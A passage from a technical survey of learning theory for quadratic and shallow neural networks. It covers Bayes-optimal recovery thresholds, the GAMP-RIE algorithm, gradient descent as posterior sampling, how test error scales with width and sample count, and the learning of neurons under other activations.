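Maillard and colleagues use uncentred labels. For large d, the trace of S* is almost the same for every random draw of the teacher's weights, so a learner who knows the distribution of those weights can centre the labels without losing information. The centred labels are ⟨Z_i, S*⟩ plus noise, as in the weight-decay calculation, and Maillard and colleagues also replace the Z_i with Gaussian matrices.

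In this limit the n labels are as informative about S* as a single noisy copy of the whole matrix,

R = S* + τG,

where G is a symmetric Gaussian matrix. The noise level satisfies the same equation as under weight decay, τ² = (2e + v)d²/(4n), but e is now the smallest error with which anyone can estimate S* from R.

This denoising problem has an explicit solution because the distribution of S* has no preferred directions. The best estimate keeps the eigenvectors of R and changes each eigenvalue ρ_j to

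ρ_j − 2τ² × (the average of 1/(ρ_j − ρ_k) over the other eigenvalues).

Noise spreads eigenvalues apart, and the correction moves them back. For example, when r/d = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the noise eigenvalues lie between about −0.18 and 0.18. The correction changes an eigenvalue of 0.1, which is in this range, to about 0.001, and an eigenvalue of 3 to 2.99. Weight decay has to subtract the same amount from both. The best shift for small noise, 0.059, changes them to 0.041 and 2.94, so some noise remains and the teacher's eigenvalue is too small.

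The error of the optimal estimate is

e = τ² − (4π²/3) τ⁴ ∫ρ(x)³ dx,

where ρ(x) is the density of the eigenvalues of R. Together with the noise equation, this leaves one unknown to solve for numerically.

### The recovery threshold

Without label noise, the threshold follows from the case of small τ. The optimal correction then removes the noise in all directions that the teacher ignores. It changes the teacher's own eigenvalues by an amount of order τ², which is negligible next to the noise. As under weight decay, the threshold is n/d² = K/2, where K is the ratio of the error to τ². Only the first of the three terms of K remains, the noise in the teacher's r directions, which is 1 − (1 − r/d)². This gives

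n/d² = r/d − (r/d)²/2 for r ≤ d, and 1/2 for r ≥ d.

For r/d = 0.2 this is 0.36/2 = 0.18.

The formula is the parameter count rd − r(r − 1)/2 divided by d², for large d. With fewer samples than free parameters, the rank-r matrices that fit the labels form a continuous family, and no method can tell which of them is S*. The new result is that no more samples than this minimum are necessary. Weight decay comes close to the minimum for wide teachers, needing about 13 per cent more samples at r/d = 0.5, but it needs 42 per cent more at r/d = 0.2 and about 90 per cent more at r/d = 0.05.

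Below the threshold, the optimal error falls continuously from 1 with no data to 0. The starting value is 1 for a learner given the average of S*, whereas always predicting zero gives 1.2 at r/d = 0.2. For this ratio, the slope in n/d² near the threshold is −12, so the error is still about 0.12 at n = 0.17d². For r much larger than d, the curve becomes the straight line 1 − 2n/d². Kernel ridge regression with a vanishing penalty has the same error if it is given the average of S*, so a network has no advantage over a kernel method for such a teacher, whose matrix has no low-rank structure.

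### Narrow teachers

When r/d is small, the optimal error has a simple formula in terms of t = n/(rd), the number of samples per teacher weight. Rescale the teacher's nonzero eigenvalues to 1, and let s be the noise variance in these units. If s < 1, each teacher eigenvalue appears in R at 1 + s, and the optimal correction changes it to 1 − s. The eigenvector of R has a squared overlap of 1 − s with the true direction, so the error per direction is 1 − (1 − s)² = s(2 − s). The noise equation without label noise is e = 2ts. Equating the two gives s = 2(1 − t), and hence

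e = 4t(1 − t) for ½ ≤ t ≤ 1.

The error is 1 for smaller t and 0 for larger t. The table compares it with the error under vanishing weight decay in the same limit.

| n/(rd) | Lowest possible error | Vanishing weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods start to learn at rd/2 samples, but weight decay needs 3·rd samples to recover the teacher, although rd samples are enough to determine it. With noisy labels and large n, the optimal error is about (v/2)·rd/n, and the error under weight decay with a fixed penalty is again three times as large.

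Maillard and colleagues obtain the same narrow-teacher formula by fixing the number of hidden units, letting d grow, and then increasing the number of units. The formula therefore also holds approximately for teachers with a moderately large, fixed number of units.

### GAMP-RIE

The posterior average is an integral over rd weights, so knowing its error does not provide a way to compute it. Maillard and colleagues propose a polynomial-time algorithm, GAMP-RIE, that reaches the optimal error in their calculations. It combines generalised approximate message passing with the eigenvalue correction above, a rotationally invariant estimator. The algorithm starts from a random matrix S drawn from the same distribution as the teacher's. At every step, it uses the prediction errors to compute a matrix R that behaves like S* + τG, and estimates τ from the size of these errors. It computes R in essentially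 the same way as the algorithm that Erba and colleagues used to analyse weight decay. It then keeps the eigenvectors of R, corrects the eigenvalues with the formula above, and uses the result as the new S.

GAMP-RIE has to know the eigenvalue distribution of S* and the noise level, whereas weight decay has a single parameter to tune.

With r/d = 0.5, simulations at d = 100 and d = 200 agree closely with the predicted optimal error, with and without noise. In every case Maillard and colleagues examined, the equations for the algorithm's error had a single fixed point, which corresponds to the optimal error.

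### Gradient descent as a sampler

Practitioners use gradient descent, which makes no explicit use of a prior. Maillard and colleagues ran it on plain quadratic networks with r/d = 0.5 and d = 100 or 200. The student was exactly as wide as the teacher, and its starting weights came from the same distribution as the teacher's. Networks narrower than d can have bad local minima, but without label noise, the test error of a single run was consistently very close to twice the optimal error. Averaging the matrices S from 64 random starts on the same data brought the error close to the optimum.

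One would expect a factor of two if each run drew a matrix at random from the posterior. Given the data, such a matrix S and the teacher's matrix S* are independent and have the same distribution. The expected squared distance between them is therefore twice the Bayes-optimal error, which is the expected squared distance of S* from the posterior average. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) uses this relation for networks with other activations, to estimate the optimal error from single posterior samples.

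Maillard and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent samples the posterior in this setting. Their evidence is consistent with this but does not establish it, because their two measurements cover only the average and the spread of the learned matrices, and other distributions could match both.

The conjecture holds for a linear model with output w·x, a normal prior on the weights, and fewer samples than weights. Gradient descent changes w only in directions spanned by the training inputs, so the perpendicular part keeps its random starting value. A posterior draw has the same form, because the labels fix the part of w within the span and the perpendicular part is drawn from the prior. This argument fails for a quadratic network because its output is not linear in the weights.

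Maillard and colleagues offer a similar heuristic for the quadratic case. They split S into a combination of the training matrices x_ix_iᵀ and a component perpendicular to all of them. They argue that the data are uninformative about the perpendicular component, so the optimal estimate sets it to zero, and averaging over starts plausibly does the same. This cannot be literally true for a narrow teacher. The interpolator without a perpendicular component is the one that kernel ridge regression finds, and it equals S* only from about d²/2 samples, whereas the optimal estimate for r/d = 0.5 is already exact at 0.375d². Positivity and low rank constrain the perpendicular component, which an explanation of the simulations has to account for.

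In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) trained students with p/d = 0.7 on teachers with r/d = 0.5, without weight decay or label noise, and found that the final test error depended strongly on the variance of the starting weights. Gradient descent therefore cannot sample the posterior from every random start, and the match that Maillard and colleagues found may require starting weights distributed like the teacher's.

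Training also stops matching the best possible error when the labels are noisy. In runs with noise of standard deviation 0.25 inside each hidden unit (equivalent to v ≈ 0.26), the averaged matrix was nearly optimal for small n but clearly worse for larger n. From about 0.3d² samples, every start led to the same S, so averaging changed nothing. With very strong noise, this already happened at about 0.2d². Even modest weight decay also made all starts agree, but it did not bring the error down to the optimum. Langevin dynamics, which adds the right amount of random noise to each training step, is guaranteed to have the posterior as its long-run distribution if the weight decay matches the prior, whereas plain gradient descent has no such guarantee.

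A student appears to need only the same width as the teacher to reach the optimal recovery threshold. Martin and colleagues calculate, with non-rigorous methods, that when the student's width p equals the teacher's width r, the teacher becomes the only interpolator at n/d² = r/d − (r/d)²/2. With that many samples, a learner needs to know only the rank, not the distribution of the weights. They conjecture from simulations that wider students trained without weight decay need more samples. For r/d = 0.2 and p = d, their conjecture gives 0.34d² samples, nearly twice the optimal 0.18d².

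### What has been proved since 2024

Maillard and colleagues derived the error formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but has no general proof. They also sketched a rigorous argument in three steps and proved one of them, a formula for the information contained in the noisy matrix R. The other two steps, replacing the Z_i with Gaussian matrices and reducing Gaussian measurements to R, remained conjectures.

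Xu, Maillard and colleagues proved both. For the reduction, they construct a family of problems that starts with only the measurements and ends with only a noisy copy of S*. In between, the signal in the measurements fades as the copy becomes clearer. They choose how quickly the copy replaces the measurements so that they can control how the information about S* changes. This requires the information to vary little from one random teacher to another. Their proof of that fails when r = d, though they expect the formula to hold there too. They also prove that noise inside the hidden units has the same effect as noise on the labels, which Maillard and colleagues had argued without proof.

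The theorem for networks assumes some label noise, so it does not directly cover the recovery threshold. But a learner with noiseless labels could add noise to them, so its best error is at most the value the theorem gives at any noise level. Above the threshold, that value goes to zero as the noise does. Below it, there are too few equations for exact recovery.

The claims about algorithms are less well established. Existing theorems predict the error of GAMP-RIE at each step when the measurement matrices are Gaussian, but applying the prediction to actual network inputs assumes Gaussian universality for the algorithm itself. The universality theorem of Nguyen and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it requires a bounded function of the eigenvalues and the optimal correction is unbounded. The evidence that GAMP-RIE always reaches the optimal error is numerical, and the sampling behaviour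 of gradient descent is still a conjecture.

### The case of one hidden unit

Theorists had already worked out the thresholds for phase retrieval, which is the case r = 1. Maillard and colleagues list the following results for large d, with Gaussian inputs, a normal prior and no noise.

| Samples | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5d | an estimate better than chance |
| d | exact recovery, ignoring computing time |
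| about 1.13d | exact recovery by approximate message passing |

The first two values match the narrow-teacher formula, in which learning starts at n = rd/2 and recovery occurs at n = rd. The last value has no counterpart in that formula. In phase retrieval, approximate message passing needs about 13 per cent more samples than the information limit, whereas GAMP-RIE showed no such gap for any teacher width proportional to d that Maillard and colleagues tried. A polynomial-time algorithm can recover w from d noiseless samples, but it is not robust to noise. Earlier studies also argued that gradient descent needs more samples than the optimal number in phase retrieval.

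## Width, target spectrum and how test error scales

Once a student's width reaches the input dimension, extra width changes only the scale of the weight decay. Below that, width limits the rank of S. As width grows, the test error can fall, rise, fall again and then level off. Where these changes happen depends on how quickly the target's eigenvalues decline, so the work below uses targets with many eigenvalues of very different sizes instead of r similar ones.

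### Targets with power-law eigenvalues

Girardin and colleagues give the target matrix S* the eigenvalues

s_i = √d · i^(−γ)/√ζ(2γ), for i = 1, …, d,

where ζ(2γ) is the sum of i^(−2γ) over all positive integers i. Dividing by its square root gives the learner that always predicts zero a test error of 1. The exponent γ must exceed ½, or the sum would grow without limit. For γ = 1.25, the largest eigenvalue accounts for 75 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm of S*, and the four largest for 95 per cent, but none is zero. The motivation comes from large language models, whose error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data and the size of the model. Researchers call these regularities neural scaling laws.

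A student of width p can represent at most p directions. By a classical theorem of Eckart and Young, the best matrix of rank p keeps the p largest eigenvalues of S* and drops the rest, so no training method can bring the test error below

(1/ζ(2γ)) Σ_{i>p} i^(−2γ) ≈ p^(1−2γ)/((2γ − 1)ζ(2γ)).

For γ = 1.25, doubling the width reduces this bound by a factor of about 2.8.

### The learned matrix at finite width

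Training with weight decay still minimises the squared error plus a trace penalty over PSD matrices, but now only over those of rank at most p. For centred networks and Gaussian inputs, Girardin and colleagues predict that the global minimum behaves like

Ŝ ≈ (S* + τG − θI)₊, cut to its p largest eigenvalues.

This is the formula for p ≥ d with one extra truncation. The noise level still satisfies τ² = (2e + v)d²/(4n), where e is the test error and v is the variance of the label noise. The shift θ still comes from weight decay.

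The formula for p ≥ d follows from a theorem, except for the less complete steps described earlier. The version for p < d is a prediction that Girardin and colleagues check by simulation. The proof for p ≥ d uses convexity, and the problem is no longer convex when p < d limits the rank. They also apply equations derived for n proportional to d² to cases where n is much smaller or much larger. Their target has one dominant eigenvalue, which makes it less obvious that Gaussian matrices can replace the inputs.

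### Choosing the width in one example

Take d = 400, γ = 1.25, n = 8,000 samples, noise variance v = 0.25 and negligible weight decay. The first seven target eigenvalues are 17.3, 7.3, 4.4, 3.1, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.5.

By the rule already used for narrow teachers, an eigenvalue s > τ appears at s + τ²/s, with a squared overlap of 1 − τ²/s². Learning this direction therefore leaves a squared error of

(s + τ²/s)² + s² − 2s(s + τ²/s)(1 − τ²/s²) = 2τ² + 3τ⁴/s².

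We get e by summing this error over the p learned directions, dividing by d, and adding the contribution from the directions the student misses. Because τ depends on e (here τ² = 10e + 1.25), we have to solve for both together.

| Width p | Missing directions | Noise in learned directions | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.020 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.029 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
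| 4 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.114 |

The best width is four, although up to 400 units would be useful to the student with unlimited data. In general, the p directions the student learns add about 2pτ²/d (of order pd/n) to the test error, and the directions it leaves out add about p^(1−2γ). The two contributions balance when p is of order (n/d)^(1/(2γ)).

### Fitting noise, and improving again

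Once the student has more units than there are target eigenvalues above the noise level, the extra units pick up the largest eigenvalues of the noise matrix, which are close to 2τ. Each adds about 4τ²/d to the test error. With p such units, e ≈ 4pτ²/d, and substituting this into the equation for τ² gives

e ≈ v·pd/(n − 2pd).

While 2pd is much smaller than n, the test error grows in proportion to width, as vpd/n. As 2pd approaches n, the error grows faster, because a larger test error means more noise in the learned matrix, which increases the test error again. The formula diverges at n = 2pd, which is p = 10 in the example, but weight decay keeps the peak finite.

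Beyond the peak, the student fits all labels, including their noise, and the vanishing weight decay selects the fit with the smallest trace. Noise then takes up almost all p units. In Girardin and colleagues' solution, the noise eigenvalues are all about nτ/(pd), so they sum to nτ/d at any width. A wider student spreads this sum over more eigenvalues, which reduces the sum of their squares, and the test error falls as vn/(4pd).

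This improvement stops when the penalty, not the width, limits the rank. The full-width solution has only on the order of n^(3/5)d^(−1/5) nonzero eigenvalues, and additional units go unused. In the example, this happens at about 60 units. Solving the equations approximately gives a test error of about 0.20 from that width on, nearly twice the error at width four.

The table shows how these ranges scale for large d when n = d^1.5 and γ = 1.25, again with very small weight decay. When d = 400, this gives n = 8,000, the number of samples in the example.

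| Width | Main source of error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| up to d^0.2 | missing target directions | of order p^(−1.5) |
| d^0.2 to d^0.5 | noise in surplus units | vp/√d |
| d^0.5 to d^0.7 | the same noise, spread over more units | v√d/(4p) |
| above d^0.7 | noise left at full width | of order d^(−0.2) |

The prediction cannot be exact around the peak. A student with 10 units has 4,000 weights, which have probability zero of fitting 8,000 noisy labels exactly. Counting free parameters, an exact fit takes at least 21 units. Girardin and colleagues' own stability test is further evidence of this weakness. They find that it fails whenever the rank limit cuts through the bulk of the noise eigenvalues, unless n is much larger than d² log d. It succeeds at widths where every learned direction stands out from the noise. The parameter count moves the point of exact fit by only about a factor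 of two, so it does not contradict the exponents.

Other settings have fewer ranges. With n much larger than d², the student cannot fit the noise exactly at any width, so the error does not fall a second time. Once n also exceeds d^(1+2γ), the noise is weak enough that every added unit up to width d lowers the error. Without label noise, the error falls as p^(1−2γ) until p reaches about n/d and then stays constant.

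Strong weight decay removes the middle ranges too. The shift θ is about λ′d²/(4n), with λ′ = λ√(p/d) as before. Once λ′ is above roughly 4√(vn)/d, the shift exceeds every noise eigenvalue, and the error falls with width until the student has learned every target direction that survives the shift. If λ′ is far above n/d^1.5, or if n is far below d, no target direction survives and the test error stays at 1.

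### Scaling with samples at full width

Defilippis and colleagues had already worked out how the error of students with p ≥ d scales with the number of samples and the strength of weight decay. For weak weight decay and noisy labels, their prediction has four stages:

- For n well below d, the student learns nothing useful.
- The error then falls as (d/n)^(1−1/(2γ)), as more target eigenvalues emerge from the noise.
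- From n of order d^(1+4γ/(14γ−5)), fitted noise dominates, and the error rises to a peak at n of order d².
- After the peak it falls as d²/n.

For γ = 1.25, the rise begins at about n = d^1.4, so with fewer samples a full-width network can fit the noise without worsening the exponent.

They also split the error into the target directions the student misses, the errors in the directions it learns, and the noise it fits. Each part is visible in the eigenvalues of the learned matrix. Directions learned from the target appear as isolated large eigenvalues, and the fitted noise appears as a dense group near zero.

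These scaling laws depend on the conjecture that the equations for n proportional to d² stay accurate at other sample sizes. In simulations with d from 100 to 800, the errors closely followed the predicted curves. Linear networks with one weight per coordinate in each layer have the same exponents if n/d is replaced with n and logarithms are ignored. However, fitted noise contributes a different term in those networks.

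### Simulations at d = 400

Girardin and colleagues used L-BFGS to train the network itself on ordinary inputs. For d = 400, γ = 1.25 and λ′ = √n/(10d), the measured errors agreed closely with the predictions at widths from one upwards. With the best width for each n, the error fell as n^(−0.6), the best possible rate for this γ.

With γ = 0.75, v = 0.25 and about 48,000 samples, a peak appeared in the test error as a function of width as the weight decay became weaker. The training error levelled off near the width of this peak, and the test error then fell as the network became wider.

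In a third experiment, with γ = 0.6 and about 26,500 samples, the narrow minimum and the full-width plateau have the same exponent, so the constants determine which has the lower test error. The best student was narrow when label noise was strong, but the best width jumped to the start of the plateau when the noise was weaker.

Since the training problem is non-convex for p < d, L-BFGS could have stopped at a poor local minimum. The agreement suggests it rarely did on these data, but the runs do not cover other targets or inputs.

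### Weight decay, width or pruning

Girardin and colleagues compare three ways to keep noise out of the learned matrix. One can tune weight decay, tune the width, or train a full-width network and then prune it, which here means keeping only the largest eigenvalues of S. For noisy labels, each can reach the Bayes-optimal rate, which is

(d/n)^(1−1/(2γ)) for d ≪ n ≪ d^(1+2γ), and d²/n for larger n.

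The conditions differ:

- Weight decay must satisfy λ′ ≈ √n/d up to a constant, and the width must be at least of order (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), or d if that is smaller. A narrower student is limited by its missing directions.
- Tuning the width works if λ′ is not above that order. A width of order (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), capped at d, is enough, although with few samples a much wider student can have a smaller constant.
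- Pruning works if the full-width network had weak weight decay, and the same number of eigenvalues is enough. It helps only when the network has fitted harmful noise, so never beyond n = d^(1+2γ).

"Optimal" here refers to the exponent, and the constants can differ. For the example with 8,000 samples, solving the equations approximately gives a test error of 0.20 for a full-width network with negligible weight decay. The error is about 0.13 with the best weight decay, about 0.12 after pruning to four or five eigenvalues, and about 0.11 when training at width four.

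Pruning and weight decay both train at full width, where there are no bad local minima. Pruning also needs only one training run, whereas the other two need a new run for each setting. It is also less sensitive to the exact choice, because a full-width network spreads the fitted noise over many small eigenvalues, and keeping a few too many of them does little harm. With n = d^1.5 and γ = 1.25, keeping anywhere between d^0.2 and d^0.6 eigenvalues gives the optimal exponent, whereas a student trained at width d^0.5 has an error of order one.

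This kind of pruning acts on eigenvalues, whereas practitioners usually remove neurons. After training with weight decay, the lengths of individual weight vectors are not very informative, because rotating the neurons changes their lengths without changing S or the penalty. Group lasso, which penalises the sum of the lengths ‖w_j‖ instead of their squares, removes this freedom. For example, one neuron with weights (2, 0) computes the same function as four neurons with weights (1, 0). The weight decay penalty is 4 in both cases, but the group lasso penalty is 2 for the single neuron and 4 for the four. For any S, the group lasso penalty is smallest with one neuron per eigenvector, where it equals √λ₁ + … + √λ_d, with λ_i the eigenvalues of S. Removing neurons with short weight vectors is then the same as removing small eigenvalues.

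Rajaraman, Devvrit and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee for this approach in *Greedy Pruning with Group Lasso Provably Generalizes for Matrix Sensing*. They consider approximate local minima of the squared error plus a smoothed group lasso penalty. Removing every neuron whose weight vector is shorter than an explicit threshold leaves exactly as many neurons as the rank of the target, with a small training loss, and further gradient descent then converges quickly. Without the penalty, many neurons can have lengths comparable to the longest, so this pruning rule fails. Their theorem assumes a target of exact low rank, whereas the prediction of Girardin and colleagues covers targets whose spectrum has no clear cut-off and gives the rate at which the error falls with n.

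### Where gradient flow ends at finite width

Martin and colleagues reached the same equations from the training dynamics. They studied gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps) for p and r proportional to d and n proportional to d². In their calculation, the finite training set adds noise to the weights and makes each update depend on earlier ones. They assume that with weight decay this dependence fades and the noise stops changing. The dynamics then reduce to gradient flow on the problem of approximating one fixed noisy matrix, S* + τG, by a matrix of rank p. From almost every starting point, this flow ends at the p largest positive eigenvalues of that matrix after the shift.

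This supports the assumption that training finds the global minimum when p < d. An analysis of training with added random noise, in the limit of vanishing noise, also supports it. This evidence is not a proof, because the derivation of the dynamics and the fading-memory assumption are both non-rigorous. Simulations at d = 100 agreed closely with the predicted errors and eigenvalues, including for students only slightly wider than the teacher.

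The rank limit has no effect once p reaches the rank of the full-width solution, which is usually well below d. For a teacher with r = 0.2d, noiseless labels and vanishing weight decay, the number of samples needed for recovery rises from the optimal 0.18d² at p = r to about 0.247d² at p = 0.3d, and reaches its full-width value at p ≈ 0.44d. When the teacher's rank is unknown, a student that is only moderately too wide therefore already needs most of the extra samples that a full-width student would need.

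The speed of training also changes at the width where the rank limit stops mattering. The squared distance to the final matrix shrinks as t^(−3) with training time t above this width, but only as t^(−1) below it. With noisy labels, the test error can reach a minimum during training and then rise, even with some weight decay.

### Scaling with training time

Other results analyse online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on a new sample at each step instead of reusing a fixed training set. The number of steps therefore equals the number of samples, and the student has no interpolation peak because it never refits old labels. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, prove scaling laws in this setting for centred quadratic networks. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow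 neural networks*, prove them for activations other than the square. The table lists both results alongside the other analyses.

| | What varies | Student width | Labels | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defilippis and colleagues | samples, weight decay | p ≥ d | noisy or noiseless | prediction, simulations |
| Girardin and colleagues | samples, width, weight decay | any | noisy or noiseless | prediction, simulations |
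| Martin and colleagues | n/d², p/d, weight decay | proportional to d | noisy or noiseless | prediction, simulations |
| Ben Arous and colleagues | training time or online samples, width | fixed, or proportional to r | noiseless | theorem |
| Ren and colleagues | online steps or samples, width | slightly above the number of neurons to recover | noiseless | theorem, not for squares |

With unlimited data, the student learns a direction with target eigenvalue s_i after a time proportional to 1/s_i, as in the earlier calculation for gradient descent from small weights. For a power-law target this time grows as i^γ, so after a rescaled time t the student has learned about t^(1/γ) directions. The rest contribute an error of order t^(−(2γ−1)/γ). Adding the limit set by width, Ben Arous and colleagues prove that for γ > ½ the error is of order

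t^(−(2γ−1)/γ) + p^(−(2γ−1)).

For γ = 1.25 the exponents are −1.2 for time and −1.5 for width. Each direction appears suddenly after a long delay, but many such steps at different times add up to a smooth curve. The proof is difficult because the student's neurons interact. Ben Arous and colleagues use the fact that if one starting matrix S exceeds another by a PSD matrix, the difference stays PSD throughout training. This lets them bound the true path between two simpler ones, in which each direction evolves independently.

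They prove the same law for online SGD, with time replaced by the number of steps times the step size. On the order of d samples, up to powers of log d, are enough to get close to the best possible error at the student's width, whereas kernel methods need on the order of d². Their algorithm keeps the weight vectors perpendicular and equal in length, then fits their lengths on a few fresh samples. They conjecture that ordinary SGD obeys the same law, and a simulation with d = 3,200 and r = 2,400 supports this.

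These exponents cannot be compared directly with those for a fixed training set. For γ > ½ the theorem keeps the student's width constant as d grows, and the step size shrinks faster than 1/d by powers of log d. The number of samples therefore exceeds the number of weights by a factor that grows with d, whereas the two are comparable in Girardin and colleagues' most interesting ranges.

For γ < ½ the target has no small set of dominant directions. The student must learn a constant fraction of the r directions, so its width must be proportional to r. The theorem requires d·r^(1+γ) samples, up to logarithmic factors. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that d·r samples are enough, and their theorem gives this when all eigenvalues are equal.

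Ren and colleagues obtain the same two exponents for even activations whose expansion in Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian inputs, has no constant or squared term. Here no matrix S summarises the network, so the student has to find the teacher's individual neurons, which takes far longer. If the lowest degree in the expansion is k, the number of samples grows at least as d^(k−1), which is d³ for k = 4. The exponents for time and width therefore do not depend on the link to matrix sensing, though the small number of samples comes from the squared activation.

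## Other activations, other inputs and deeper networks

Almost all the results so far assume a squared activation, a single hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. With another activation, the labels still measure a matrix but also include terms that depend on individual neurons. Correlated inputs mainly change the effect of weight decay, while discrete inputs can make parts of the matrix impossible to determine from the labels. A second hidden layer replaces the matrix with a much larger array.

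### Splitting an activation into orders

Suppose the inputs are standard normal and every weight vector has length one, so that each weighted sum z = w·x is a standard normal variable. Any activation φ that does not grow too fast is then a sum of Hermite polynomials:

φ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + (μ₂/2)(z² − 1) + (μ₃/6)(z³ − 3z) + …

These polynomials are uncorrelated when z is standard normal. The coefficient μ_ℓ is the average of the product of φ(z) and the ℓ-th polynomial, and the term of order ℓ contributes μ_ℓ²/ℓ! to the variance of φ(z).

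For a teacher v₁φ(w₁·x) + … + v_rφ(w_r·x), the first-order terms add up to μ₁ times the inner product of x with the vector Σ v_iw_i. The second-order terms add up to

(μ₂/2)⟨xxᵀ − I, S*⟩ with S* = Σ v_iw_iw_iᵀ,

which is the output of a centred quadratic network with fixed output weights. The third-order terms are linear in a tensor with three indices, whose entries are sums of v_i times three coordinates of w_i. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, describe learning such a teacher as a tensor sensing problem in which all the tensors come from the same weights.

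The table shows the sizes of these objects for d = 100 and how much each order contributes to the variance of one ReLU unit, φ(z) = max(z, 0).

| Order | What the labels measure | Free entries | Share of ReLU variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a vector | 100 | 73% |
| 2 | a matrix | 5,050 | 23% |
| 3 | a tensor with three indices | 171,700 | 0% |
| 4 | a tensor with four indices | 4,421,275 | 2% |
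| 5 and above | larger tensors | more | 1% |

With n of order d², there is ample data to estimate the vector and about enough to estimate the matrix, but far too little to estimate the tensors entry by entry. However, a teacher with 50 hidden units has only 5,000 weights, so there may be enough data to find the weights themselves.

### Higher orders identify the neurons

Rotating a quadratic network's neurons among themselves does not change its output, so one cannot recover the individual neurons from the data. Cubic activations remove this freedom to rotate. In the earlier example with weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weighted sums at x = (1, 2) were 1 and 3, and a rotation by 45 degrees changed them to √8 and √2. The sum of their squares stays at 10, but the sum of their cubes falls from 28 to about 25.5.

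If the weight vectors are linearly independent and the output weights are positive, the third-order tensor determines every weight vector, up to the order of the neurons. A student that learned this tensor would therefore contain the teacher's neurons.

### Why a student can treat them as noise

A student can learn S* even if each of its neurons only weakly resembles many of the teacher's, but it cannot learn the higher-order tensors this way. The correlation between the order-ℓ terms of two neurons is the ℓ-th power of the inner product of their weight vectors. For d = 100, a student neuron with random weights has inner products of about 0.1 in magnitude with each of the teacher's 50 neurons. The squares of these sum to about 0.5, but the fourth powers sum to only 0.015. A perfect match with one teacher neuron would add 1 at every order.

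The higher-order terms of many neurons also add up to a nearly normal variable that is uncorrelated with the first two orders. To a student that has not found the neurons, this variable is indistinguishable from label noise. For a ReLU teacher whose output weights average zero and have mean square one, with the sum over units divided by √r, the higher-order terms have variance 0.011 and the matrix part has variance 0.080. So even with noiseless labels, the student's task is a matrix sensing problem whose noise variance is 14 per cent of the signal variance. With any amount of data, its test error cannot fall below 0.011 until it starts to find individual neurons.

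The matrix part is centred, so the relevant results for a network with a trainable bias are those for centred data. Barbier and colleagues used this correspondence to extend GAMP-RIE, the algorithm that reaches the optimal error for quadratic teachers, to other activations. The mapping to a matrix problem is exact only for the squared activation, but the extended algorithm's error followed the prediction for a student that learns only the matrix.

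### When single neurons become learnable

Simulations by Cui and colleagues, with n of order d², gave early evidence that networks can go further. They used d = 30, a teacher with 20 hidden units and noiseless labels. Kernel regression learned only the best quadratic approximation. A network with 30 hidden units, trained with Adam, reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁵, roughly a thousand times lower than kernel regression's.

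Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, calculated the critical sample ratio n/d² at which the best possible student starts to recover individual teacher neurons. Below this ratio, in what they call the universal phase, the lowest possible error is the same for any distribution of the teacher's weights with mean 0 and variance 1, so a teacher with weights of +1 and −1 is as hard to learn as one with normally distributed weights. Above the critical ratio, individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons and the error drops, a change they call specialisation.

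For a ReLU teacher with r/d = 0.5, equal output weights and label noise of variance 0.1, they put the transition at n ≈ 5.54d². With d = 100, that is about 55,400 samples for 5,000 weights. The large number makes sense because the neurons can be identified only from the terms above second order, and the noise variance is about nine times the variance of those terms.

The squared activation has no such transition when the weights are normally distributed. If the teacher's weights are all +1 or −1 and the student's prior reflects this, a transition occurs, because rotating such neurons usually gives weights other than +1 and −1, so the prior breaks the rotational symmetry.

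In the later paper, Barbier and colleagues let the output weights differ. Neurons with larger output weights are easier to detect and emerge first. With four possible output weights, two of each sign, there are two transitions, and the second lowers the error much less than the first. With normally distributed output weights, the theory gives a continuous sequence of transitions.

Odd activations, such as tanh, have no second-order term. When the teacher's activation is tanh(2z), the student's test error therefore stays constant in the universal phase, because the student has already learned the linear part and there is no matrix to learn.

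These predictions come from the replica method. For one hidden layer, Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the theory is exact when the activation has no second-order term. When there is a second-order term, their calculation replaces the true distribution of S* with a simpler one, and they can neither confirm nor rule out that the result is exact. This can be checked for the squared activation with normal weights, because Xu, Maillard and colleagues have proved the correct formula for that case. For r/d below about 1, the equations of Barbier and colleagues appear to predict some alignment with single neurons, which the proved formula rules out. The discrepancy in the quantity they maximise is at most about 1 per cent, and they suspect it could be a numerical error.

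### Whether training gets there

An algorithm may not find the neurons quickly even when there are enough data to identify them. Barbier and colleagues tested Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws approximate samples from the posterior distribution of the weights, starting both from random weights. When the teacher's output weights took only a few values, both methods quickly reached the error of a student that knows only the matrix, or twice that error, and then stopped improving. The time they needed to improve further grew exponentially with d. With normally distributed output weights, the evidence was inconclusive.

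The success of Cui and colleagues' network is consistent with this, because their teacher had normally distributed output weights. Their dimension was also only 30, so training may be short even if its length grows exponentially with dimension.

For a ReLU teacher with equal output weights, Adam stalled at twice the universal error, the same factor that Maillard and colleagues found for single runs of gradient descent on quadratic networks. With tanh(2z), it stalled close to the universal error. Barbier and colleagues attribute the difference to tanh(2z) having no second-order term, because a student that learns only a linear function behaves like linear regression, which has no factor-of-two gap.

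They also found that extra width brought the error closer to the universal value in a reasonable training time, but not below it. The average of s independent posterior samples has an error of (1 + 1/s) times the optimum. With a ReLU teacher of 100 units, a student with 500 units trained by Adam reached 1.2 times the universal error, which is the error expected from averaging five samples, as if the student contained five separate students.

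### Neurons of unequal importance
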